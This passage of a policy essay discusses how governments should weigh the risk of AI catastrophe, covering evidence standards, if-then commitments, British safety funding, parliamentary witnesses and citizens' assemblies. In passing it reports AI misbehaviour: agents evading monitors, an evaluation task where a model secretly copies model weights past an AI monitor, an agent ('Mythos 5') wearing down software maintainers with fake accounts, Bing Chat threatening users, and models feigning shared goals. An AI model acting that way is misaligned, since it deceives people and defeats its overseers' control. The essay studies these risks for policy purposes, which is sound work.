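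For AI, the formula matters most when someone dismisses the danger altogether. Suppose an adviser gives the minister an argument that AI could never cause a catastrophe, and she is 90% sure the argument is sound. If it isn't, she would accept the experts' 3%. Her estimate should be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.3%, which is enough to justify the 1-unit precaution. If someone instead argues that catastrophe is nearly certain, any doubt about the argument lowers the estimate, while a moderate estimate hardly changes.

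### The evidence dilemma

Better evidence would help with all of these difficulties, but waiting for it is risky. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. AI systems can improve noticeably within a month, while a major law usually takes years. Some of the evidence may never arrive, because companies keep the results of internal tests to themselves and use models that outsiders have never seen.

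The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, describes the same dilemma. The two reports' agreement is not fully independent, because Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel that produced the other.

The dilemma is more severe for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks range from minor to disastrous, so officials can learn from small ones. A loss of control might begin with small failures too, such as the incidents of July 2026, but the first large failure might be irreversible. The case for acting before the evidence is conclusive is strongest for dangers that might give no warning that people could survive.

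### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 15 other researchers, argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

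Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on unprecedented harms until they happen. Companies employ or fund many of the researchers and choose what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

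Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which stressed scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can misuse demands for evidence, but not how often they do. It also uses only cases in which the doubters were wrong. In the case of swine flu, the experts who thought the threat did not yet justify vaccinating everyone turned out to be right.

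Most usefully, Casper and colleagues separate two types of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, and *process* rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules straight away, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering the most capable models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute to study AI.

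This applies the threshold rule to a precaution that imposes very little burden. Casper and colleagues call the main drawback of registration, some unnecessary paperwork, practically negligible. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent risk assessments, which need skilled staff and secure access to the models. A process rule also doesn't reduce the danger by itself. If nobody reads the reports that companies file, the rule prevents no harm and doesn't justify even a small burden.

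The two groups have since moved closer together. In July 2025, Bommasani, all of the original co-authors and three others urged governments to act even while evidence was scarce. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They too mentioned the tobacco industry's use of inconclusive studies. They also disclosed their ties to AI companies. Casper and colleagues had criticised five of them for omitting these ties from the 2024 article.

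The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence should justify a restriction, and what a model's risk should be compared with. Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, is a sensible measure if AI gives a criminal information that a search engine already provides. It is less helpful for loss of control, because search engines don't pose that risk and so aren't a useful baseline. It can also mislead if companies compare each model only with the one before, because small increases compound. If every release is 10% riskier than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from.

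### Deciding in advance

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on what would change their minds. In an *if-then commitment*, a company or government promises to take certain measures if specified evidence appears. Karnofsky (2024) gives the form for AI: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with deployment delayed if necessary. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and monitor a model's use if the model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon.

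*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Karnofsky's case for such conditional promises, which is that they let people prepare without first agreeing whether the danger is imminent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, until a model meets the condition, the promise requires only designing and running the tests. A sceptic who is sure that no model will ever have the capability should therefore expect the promise to be a very small burden.

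The threshold rule can help a government choose the condition. Suppose the minister puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.8% and is considering the 10-unit precaution, which has a threshold of 2%. A test result that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not would raise her estimate to about 2.4%, which is above the threshold, so she can announce now that she will act if her laboratory finds such a result. An agent's repeated success in evading its monitors might qualify, though how much more likely that would be if the catastrophe were coming is again a matter of judgement.

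She also has to decide what happens if the test is inconclusive. The developers that added safeguards in 2025, when tests could not rule out a danger, put the burden of proof on the claim that their models were safe. If they had required tests to confirm the danger first, they could have released the models without those safeguards.

Promises like these hold only while companies are willing to keep them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing problems of collective action. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors and may not make anyone safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have raised it when it made the promise.

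A clause in OpenAI's framework, quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the least careful company could end up setting the standard for the others.

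Companies may also explain away a warning sign when it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI system behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. It argues that AI systems have already met or nearly met these conditions, so companies should pause. Choosing the conditions after the events weakens this argument, because people in 2020 might have chosen others, or might have been wrong to think that these signalled catastrophe. There would be much less room for dispute if a specific condition had been written down in 2020.

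*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes giving states the power to verify and enforce developers' commitments. That would partly solve the problem of competition, at least within one country, because every company would face the same condition. The minister could put her two findings into law and have someone other than the companies run the tests. She should also name the findings that would lead her to lift the restrictions, so that they don't become permanent if the alarm was false.

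## What does each framing lead institutions to research?

The minister's laboratory can find the two warning signs she named only if someone has funded the tests. If she saw AI catastrophe mainly as a public fear, she would fund surveys and psychology research instead. Researchers already do both kinds of work.

| | Research on the fear | Research on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How anxious are people about AI, and why? | Could this AI system get past its safeguards? |
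| Method | Questionnaires, and experiments on readers | Tests of AI models, and attacks on their safeguards |
| Output | Anxiety scores, and advice on raising trust | Measurements of what models can do, and ways to make them safer |
| Who pays | Mostly universities | Governments and AI companies |

### Measuring anxiety

Wang and Wang developed the AI Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire that other researchers have since adopted. Their *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022) treats AI anxiety mainly as a matter of jobs and skills. They observe that AI may require millions of people to change careers or retrain, and use the scale to predict how motivated people are to learn.

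The scale has four dimensions, according to *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety* (2026), an Indian study that used it. "Learning" covers unease about having to master AI tools, "job replacement" covers the fear of losing work to them, and "AI configuration" covers discomfort with humanlike machines. "Sociotechnical blindness" means forgetting that people and institutions control what AI does. This dimension comes closest to covering catastrophe, because it includes fears of AI getting out of control.

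A translator who dreads retraining and expects to lose her job could therefore score high even if she thinks human extinction is impossible, while a retired engineer who expects extinction could score low because he has no job to lose and enjoys learning new software. Some newer questionnaires cover a machine revolt separately.

The Indian study reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.964 for the scale, where 1 is the maximum and a higher value means people answer related questions more consistently. It also reports a criterion-related validity of 0.864, meaning the scores agree closely with a separate measure. These are good results for a questionnaire, but a questionnaire can measure fear well whether or not the danger is real.

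A high score on a fear scale shows how strong a fear is, not how great the danger is. If AI engineers scored much higher than everyone else, that would be a good reason to ask them what they had seen, but only their answers would be evidence of the danger.

Anxiety research can answer other questions that matter to institutions, such as who is suffering and what makes it worse. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, for example, investigates whether reading stories about AI replacing workers can make people anxious about their own jobs. A health service could use the answer, but an editor who learned that such stories cause anxiety would still have to find out whether they were accurate, because true stories can frighten people too.

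### Lowering the perceived threat

Some researchers want to reduce the fear as well as measure it. In *Are the robots taking over?*, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) describe their work as an attempt at "calming anxiety where common fiction has aroused it". Hilliard and Kazim work at Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, and Hilliard is also at Goldsmiths, University of London.

They deal with the hazard quickly, citing the median estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament and concluding that the threat of AI completely taking over is low. They then ask why people worry anyway. Their answers include films, negative news coverage and little experience of using AI, but they emphasize a lack of education about what AI can and can't do.

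Even a low probability of extinction is a large risk when about 8 billion people are alive. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate corresponds to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI experts' 3% estimate to 240 million. Someone who accepts these estimates can't also treat the danger as a misunderstanding, though a reader may distrust both.

The case for education is also weaker than it looks. Hilliard and colleagues report that regular users of generative AI are almost twice as likely as non-users to be optimistic about it. Using AI may make people optimistic, but optimists may also be more willing to use it. And in the tournament they cite, the AI experts gave the higher estimate, so knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people less worried.

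They end with a framework for reducing both the actual and the perceived threat. They recommend that developers explain their systems, monitor them and reduce the risks, that policymakers pass and enforce laws specific to AI, and that individuals seek training and balanced news. Several of these steps would make AI safer regardless of how people felt about it. But they recommend that academics study how well laws and companies' self-governance improve "trust and other outcomes". If trust is the measure, a law that reassured people would count as a success even if it made no system safer.

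Hilliard and colleagues collected no data of their own, so they can't show that the framework would reduce public fear. The framework's advice also has to change as AI does. They wrote in 2024 that exaggerated accounts of AI's abilities were feeding public fear. A teacher correcting such exaggerations in 2026 would first need to know what current systems can do, which they would learn from people who test them.

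### Testing the systems

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* sets out work in six areas: cyberattacks, science that people could misuse, crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience, and AI's influence over people. The institute prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.

Its researchers work out which abilities an AI system would need to cause such harm, then build tests for each one. To study whether a system could copy itself across the internet, they divided the problem into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks. In one, a model must copy out the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing. For cyberattacks, they have more than 80 automated tests. Specialists then probe the models by hand, because automated tests often underestimate what a model can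 do.

AISI also funds outside research, including through its £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists preventing misuse, wider adoption of AI and public confidence in it among the fund's purposes. A grant holder who found that a safeguard didn't work would help prevent misuse but, at least for a while, slow adoption and reduce public confidence.

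### What the British money covers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has funding of £66 million a year. The government announced other funding twice in autumn 2026, in Narayan's written statement of 7 September and in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget.

| Amount | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £115 million | Two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents | Narayan |
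| £120 million | Extra testing, research and technical standards at AISI | HM Treasury |
| £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million), and disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) | HM Treasury |
| £130 million | A national cyber defence programme (£60 million) and a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems (£70 million) | HM Treasury |
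| £10 million a year | Research on how AI will change jobs | HM Treasury |

These amounts can't simply be added together. The £115 million is part of the Defence Investment Plan, and Narayan did not say how the two programmes would divide it. Some of it may also be included in the £165 million for biosecurity. The extra £120 million for AISI is hard to interpret without knowing how many years it covers. It would raise the institute's annual funding of £66 million by 45% if spread over four years, but would nearly triple that funding if spent in one. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports an earlier award of £240 million to AISI in 2025, which equals a little over three and a half years of funding at the current rate and probably includes the £66 million a year.

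Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the package at more than £700 million, but that includes support for British technology firms. The security items in the table that came from the Treasury add up to £415 million. Only AISI's £120 million, or 29% of that total, is mainly for studying AI systems themselves.

Most of the rest would help Britain withstand an attack. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to spot dangerous pathogens, which is different from testing whether AI helps a novice to make one. Disease surveillance is useful even if no one ever uses AI to start an epidemic, but the minister wouldn't learn from this spending whether an AI agent can evade its monitors.

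The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for the laboratory. Up to £200 million of this is in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits may be valuable to scientists, but they are not cash, and a laboratory that depends on them may find it awkward to criticise either company.

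The £10 million a year for research on jobs shows that a public fear can lead to research on a hazard. The Treasury presents this research as a response to workers' concerns about AI replacing them. The government chose to fund research into what AI will do to those workers' jobs, when it could have surveyed the workers and designed a campaign to reassure them.

### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is less secure because no statute establishes it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

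In November Congress was still negotiating those appropriations for 2027. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding for research agencies was due to run out on 11 December. A centre that doesn't know next year's budget will find it hard to start a study that lasts several years.

### What each kind of research leaves out

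Research on anxiety about AI does not assess the danger itself. An institution could survey people with the AI Anxiety Scale every year and steadily lower the average score by improving its leaflets, even as AI systems became more capable of evading control.

Research on the hazard often leaves out distress, though AISI does study people. It has surveyed more than a thousand people about chatbots and found that most British respondents think AI should say that it isn't human and should not express emotions. It also plans to study whether taking advice from AI improves or harms users' wellbeing. But these studies concern how AI affects its users, so they would not show how many people lie awake because they expect AI to kill everyone, or whether a candid official warning would help them.

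The public has to take some of AISI's conclusions on trust, but tests of AI models can't establish whether people do. The institute says it can't publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it gives no details of its research on dual-use science, a field that includes biological weapons. This is a sensible precaution, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help them.

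Other harms are hard to test for because they don't come from a single system. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, argue that risk assessments often concentrate on the technology and overlook risks that arise from how AI, people and institutions affect one another. AISI could run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, but nobody can observe the British labour market both with and without AI under the same conditions. The institute began work on such risks in 2025, including people's over-reliance on AI and instability in markets where many agents interact. For this work, it relies on interviews, case studies and data about how organisations use AI.

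Allaham and colleagues suggest using news reports to find harms that assessors miss. They collected 31,252 articles from six countries and used an AI model to identify those about AI's effects. American outlets on the right most often covered malicious use of AI, while those on the left most often covered social, economic and environmental harms. An assessor who read only one group's coverage would get a distorted list of harms. News reports are also of limited use for assessing a catastrophe that hasn't happened, since journalists mostly report harms that have already occurred.

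Even an institution that does hazard research may judge it by unrelated measures. DSIT, the science department that then oversaw AISI, put the institute's work under the heading "technology you can trust" in its 2025–26 annual report (DSIT, 2026). The only key indicator for that heading was the percentage of adults who said they had recently come across potentially harmful content online. AISI could discover that a model was able to escape its operators, or find a way to prevent it, without changing that percentage.

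### Does the framing decide where the money goes?

None of the research described here shows that changing the framing changes funding. Allaham and colleagues measured news coverage, not budgets. The British spending fits the idea that governments fund hazard research when they see AI as a hazard, but several other explanations fit it equally well.

One possible explanation is that incidents drive spending. The July incidents had led the House of Commons science committee to question Narayan before he published his statement. Britain's change of prime minister in July may also have mattered. Technology companies may have lobbied for the parts of the October package that support British firms. The warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger could have influenced that package too, but they can't explain the £115 million, which the government had already committed.

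Research funding could also shape how governments frame the issue. Once a government funds a laboratory, the laboratory produces findings about the hazard, which ministers begin to repeat. Andy Burnham, for example, quoted AISI's letter when he spoke to MPs. Earlier governments' spending may have influenced his framing more than his framing influenced the institute's new funding.

AISI dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025 and still received its £240 million award later that year. This is only weak evidence that framing doesn't determine budgets, because the new name still described a hazard and Kyle had kept the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks, so the change of framing was small. A better study would compare many agencies that faced the same incidents but described them differently, and record what each had planned to spend beforehand. Interviews with the officials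 who set the budgets would help show whether the language influenced them or they chose it afterwards to justify the spending.

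## Who gets consulted?

Officials choose whom to consult about AI catastrophe based on what they think the problem is. If they think it is public fear, they ask pollsters to write survey questions, psychologists to interpret the answers, and communications staff to decide what to tell the public. Respondents can say how concerned they are, but the survey gives them no way to tell the government what it has missed. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge particular proposals.

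Politicians who want people to use AI can easily come to see the public as an audience. In a UK Parliament transcript, Kanishka Narayan tells a committee that Britain will benefit from AI only "if people adopt it with trust", a statement that casts the public as adopters.

Officials who investigate the hazard need people who can test an AI model, which few members of the public can do. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan said that AISI worked with the national security community, government experts and companies. He did not mention the public. Leaving the public out makes sense for testing, but is harder to defend if the same specialists also decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

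### The witnesses and the panels

On 13 October 2026 a committee of MPs held a hearing on the dangers of AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists 11 witnesses in three panels.

| Panel | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Independent specialists | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
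| Companies | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
| Government | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (business department) |

The independent panel included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least six of the eight witnesses from outside government had worked for an AI developer. Three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles, which suggests that MPs heard about the companies' tests from people who don't run them. No witness represented hospitals, power companies or trade unions, though MPs represent the public and could ask what their constituents wanted to know.

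Committees call different witnesses for different subjects. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a June panel with witnesses from a start-up group, the Federation of Small Businesses and the government's innovation agency. For the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), members of both Houses heard from a university researcher, a broadcaster and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

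The witnesses a committee hears don't determine what it concludes. In December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights also heard Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could recover from losing control of AI. But the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples such as software that profiles prisoners.

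Governments have more control over who joins the international panels. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules spread the seats across the world, but members are still chosen for their expertise.

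The EU consulted more widely when it drafted its code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from universities, companies, campaign groups and governments took part, and independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Campaigners complained that this gave companies privileged access, though it is hard to write workable rules for testing AI models without talking to the people who build them.

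### What the sheep farmers knew

Governments often leave the public out of consultations because of the deficit model, the view that people worry because they are ignorant and that accurate information will remove the worry. If both parts were true, officials would have plenty to tell the public but little to learn from it.

The evidence only slightly supports the model. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 studies from around the world and found that people who knew more about science were a little more favourable towards it. On particular subjects, such as genetically modified crops, some researchers have found that well-informed people hold stronger views, both for and against.

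The best-known case against the deficit model comes from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the grass there. The British government first said there was no cause for concern, then in June banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

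The scientists had predicted that the soil would soon bind the caesium, as clay does. But the soil on the high fells is acidic and peaty, so plants could still take up the caesium, and sheep went on eating it.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things about hill farming that the official advice had ignored. They had to sell lambs in autumn because the valleys didn't have enough grass to keep them, so a delay that seemed minor to officials in London could ruin a farm's year. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

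The farmers also asked whether some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but Wynne reports that about half of it was older, from sources that included the fire and nuclear weapons tests. Partly because of that history, the farmers had good reason to be wary of confident official statements.

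However, farmers couldn't measure caesium, and protecting people who ate lamb required instruments that could. Local knowledge corrected the advice about how sheep live and what a farm can survive. Wynne's study also covers only one case, and sociologists would be less likely to study a public that knows nothing useful about a danger.

### What the public knows about AI catastrophe

Most people have no equivalent knowledge of whether an AI agent will try to escape its developer's control. Talking to a chatbot every day teaches them little about that, just as eating lamb every Sunday doesn't teach them how caesium behaves in peat.

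But the danger also depends on what happens outside the laboratory. Hospital night staff know how long the wards could run on paper if the computers failed. Electricity engineers know which equipment they could operate by hand. Volunteers who maintain free software know how easily a stranger with several fake accounts can wear them down, which is roughly what Mythos 5 tried in July 2026. Office workers know whether anyone reads an AI agent's output before approving it. This knowledge helps in judging whether people could notice a failure and regain control, the stages for which the minister's laboratory had the weakest evidence.

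The public doesn't share this knowledge, so a national poll would miss it. An investigator would have to find the night staff and ask them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) promises that the inquiry will test official and company accounts against "the experience of those affected". No one has yet experienced an AI catastrophe, but the inquiry could start with the people whose systems the agents entered that summer.

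### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

How likely a danger is to happen is a question of fact, even if nobody can estimate it well, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority to make it. Suppose that pausing AI for two years would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% but delay a treatment for a fatal disease. A patient with that disease and a healthy parent of young children could accept both figures and still disagree about the pause.

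*Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI forces societies to decide what level of existential risk, if any, they will accept in pursuit of advanced AI. It also questions whether they are in a state to decide, because overloaded people stop thinking about remote dangers, which it calls "existential fatigue". This fatigue may be one reason so few voters who expect extinction treat it as a pressing issue.

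The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who held the October hearing, say in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". They say research, innovation and academic institutions should inform those decisions. They also list ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Without such a definition, AISI can report what a model does but has no public standard to judge it against.

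Facts and values are hard to separate when assessing catastrophic risk, because someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability. Forecasters have set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, while California's law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both thresholds reflect a view about what matters, and specialists often choose such thresholds before the public hears about a study.

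### Experts with something to gain

The people who know most about the newest AI models usually work for the companies that build them. An inquiry that excludes them loses information nobody else has, but their salaries and shares depend on what governments do next. Former employees are freer to talk, though they may still own shares, and some now run organisations that depend on public concern about AI.

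A witness with an interest in the answer can still be informative if everyone knows what the interest is. The October hearing was arranged so that the witnesses checked one another. MPs heard the former employees' warnings, immediately put them to the companies, and then questioned the government. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published before the session, listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent safety testing.

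Even MPs can find it hard to get independent technical advice. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

A conflict of interest is more serious when an adviser also has power over public money. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, and in that role he gave evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He later became the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2026 Anthropic appointed him to what the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called a global lobbying role, and he intended to keep his ARIA post.

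Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She didn't accuse Clifford of misusing either position. She asked what assessment the government had made before letting him hold both, how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing between them, and whether any conflict would be too great for recusal to solve.

Recusal, the usual remedy, means leaving the room when a decision affects one's other employer. It has some merit here, since a country that barred everyone with company ties would have few people left who understood the technology. But it works best for separate decisions, such as whether to give a particular laboratory a grant. A chair who helps set an agency's whole direction would also know which areas it planned to fund next, and he would still have that knowledge at his other job.

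Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to their employees'. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, welcome this but point out that the companies would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds. This gives rival companies little reason to trust the results, and rival governments even less.

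### The complaint about a narrow network

Some critics think the problem goes beyond individual conflicts. They say a small group of like-minded people has steered governments' attention towards catastrophe and away from present harms. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* describes links between effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and organisations including Anthropic and the think tank RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has ties to the movement, placed fellows across Washington.

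Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in the journal *AI and Ethics*, searched two large databases for academic articles on AI and existential risk and read 81 of them closely to identify their assumptions. Most of the articles' authors were computer scientists and engineers. Hardly any of the articles discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money and politics. Many quoted probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues thought made speculation seem precise.

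They also argue that the extinction narrative is already shaping policy. Their examples include Ursula von der Leyen's speech and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of extinction, to chair a working group on the EU code. Bengio also led the international safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence when they belong to the same network. The official who raised her estimate from 5% to about 10% after a company's warning would raise it to about 30% after three equally informative warnings from experts who had reached their views independently. If all three were repeating the same argument from the same colleague, she should count them as one warning and stop at about 10%. She should likewise count three sceptics as one if they learned their scepticism from one another.

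Some of the evidence for the network's power is weak, though. Bareis and colleagues write that JD Vance's ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Vance complained in Paris in 2025 about hand-wringing over safety. Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, but the governor vetoed it.

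The reviewers' search may also have exaggerated how narrow the literature is. A sociologist studying control of AI companies might never use the words "existential risk", so the search wouldn't find her work. The reviewers acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. They ran the search in September 2024, so it missed any research on the incidents of 2026.

Their complaint is strongest as advice about whom else to consult. An economist could say whether chip supplies would slow the growth that a forecast assumes, and a political scientist could say whether governments would co-operate in an emergency. Either answer might raise or lower an estimate of the hazard.

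Researchers who worry about catastrophe and those who worry about bias don't have to compete to be consulted. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) identify four ways the two camps deal with their differences: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and "critical bridging", the one they explore. In autumn 2026, the British parliament looked most like coexistence, with one committee reporting on rights and another on safety.

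### Joining the two framings

Two older procedures were designed to bring specialists and the public together. The US National Research Council proposed one in *Understanding Risk* (1996), written by a committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the official study of the swine flu campaign. *Understanding Risk* calls the procedure *analytic-deliberative*. Analysis means answering factual questions with systematic methods, and deliberation means discussing an issue and weighing one another's reasons.

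Discussion and measurement alternate throughout. At the park pond, parents and the park officer would first agree on what to find out. If the parents worry about the inlet, where they have seen cracks, the officer drills there. When she brings back the results, the parents ask about evenings, when the pond has no warden, so she counts footprints at dusk. The Council distinguishes getting the science right from getting the right science. A careful survey of ice in the middle of the pond would not be the right science if children skate only near the inlet.

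In 2005, the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based foundation, published a related framework written mainly by the sociologist Ortwin Renn. It pairs a scientific risk assessment with a concern assessment, which records people's worries. Decision-makers use both to judge whether a risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable.

The framework also matches the number of people involved to the type of risk. Agency staff can handle a simple, familiar risk. A complex one needs outside experts, and a very uncertain one also needs the people who would gain or lose from the decision. If people disagree about values, the wider public should take part. AI catastrophe is complex, uncertain and disputed, so it calls for the fullest consultation, which takes the longest.

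For AI, a concern assessment would begin with open questions, because a fixed scale could record people with different concerns as equally "very concerned". Staff would then sort the answers by the response each one needs. "The agents can get round their monitors" is a claim for the laboratory to test, "Nobody asked us" is an objection for Parliament, and "I can't sleep" is a reason to offer help.

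An institution could still use either procedure mainly to calm people. Participants who are heard politely may trust officials more even if nothing changes. One check is whether officials say beforehand which decision the discussion will inform, and publicly explain afterwards why they rejected any advice.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide. It says they can build trust and produce well-reasoned advice, but are slow, costly and hard to scale.

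*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports on the first national public assembly on AI in the United States. Forty randomly selected adults from 21 states met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. They discussed AI systems that use health records, faces, browsing histories and administrative data. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. They agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". By the end, nearly all felt able to explain what AI is and does.

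That last result is the participants' own opinion of what they had learned. The assembly shows that ordinary people can weigh AI's benefits against familiar harms. But it didn't discuss extinction or loss of control, so it leaves open how they would judge a danger that experts rate anywhere from negligible to likely.

In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a university in Lausanne, organised an assembly on AI in general. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses for people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. The organisers also surveyed the region beforehand, so they can compare public opinion with the assembly's proposals. The centre says its mission includes "informing and educating the public", so it was both host and teacher. An assembly on catastrophe would need to choose its teachers carefully, since a panel of worried experts could lead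 the same forty people to the opposite view from a panel of sceptics.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* sensibly argues that assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk society should bear and to reviewing, after an incident, whether institutions acted legitimately. Working out why an AI agent escaped is a poor task for them because it takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could help set the limits of their powers beforehand.

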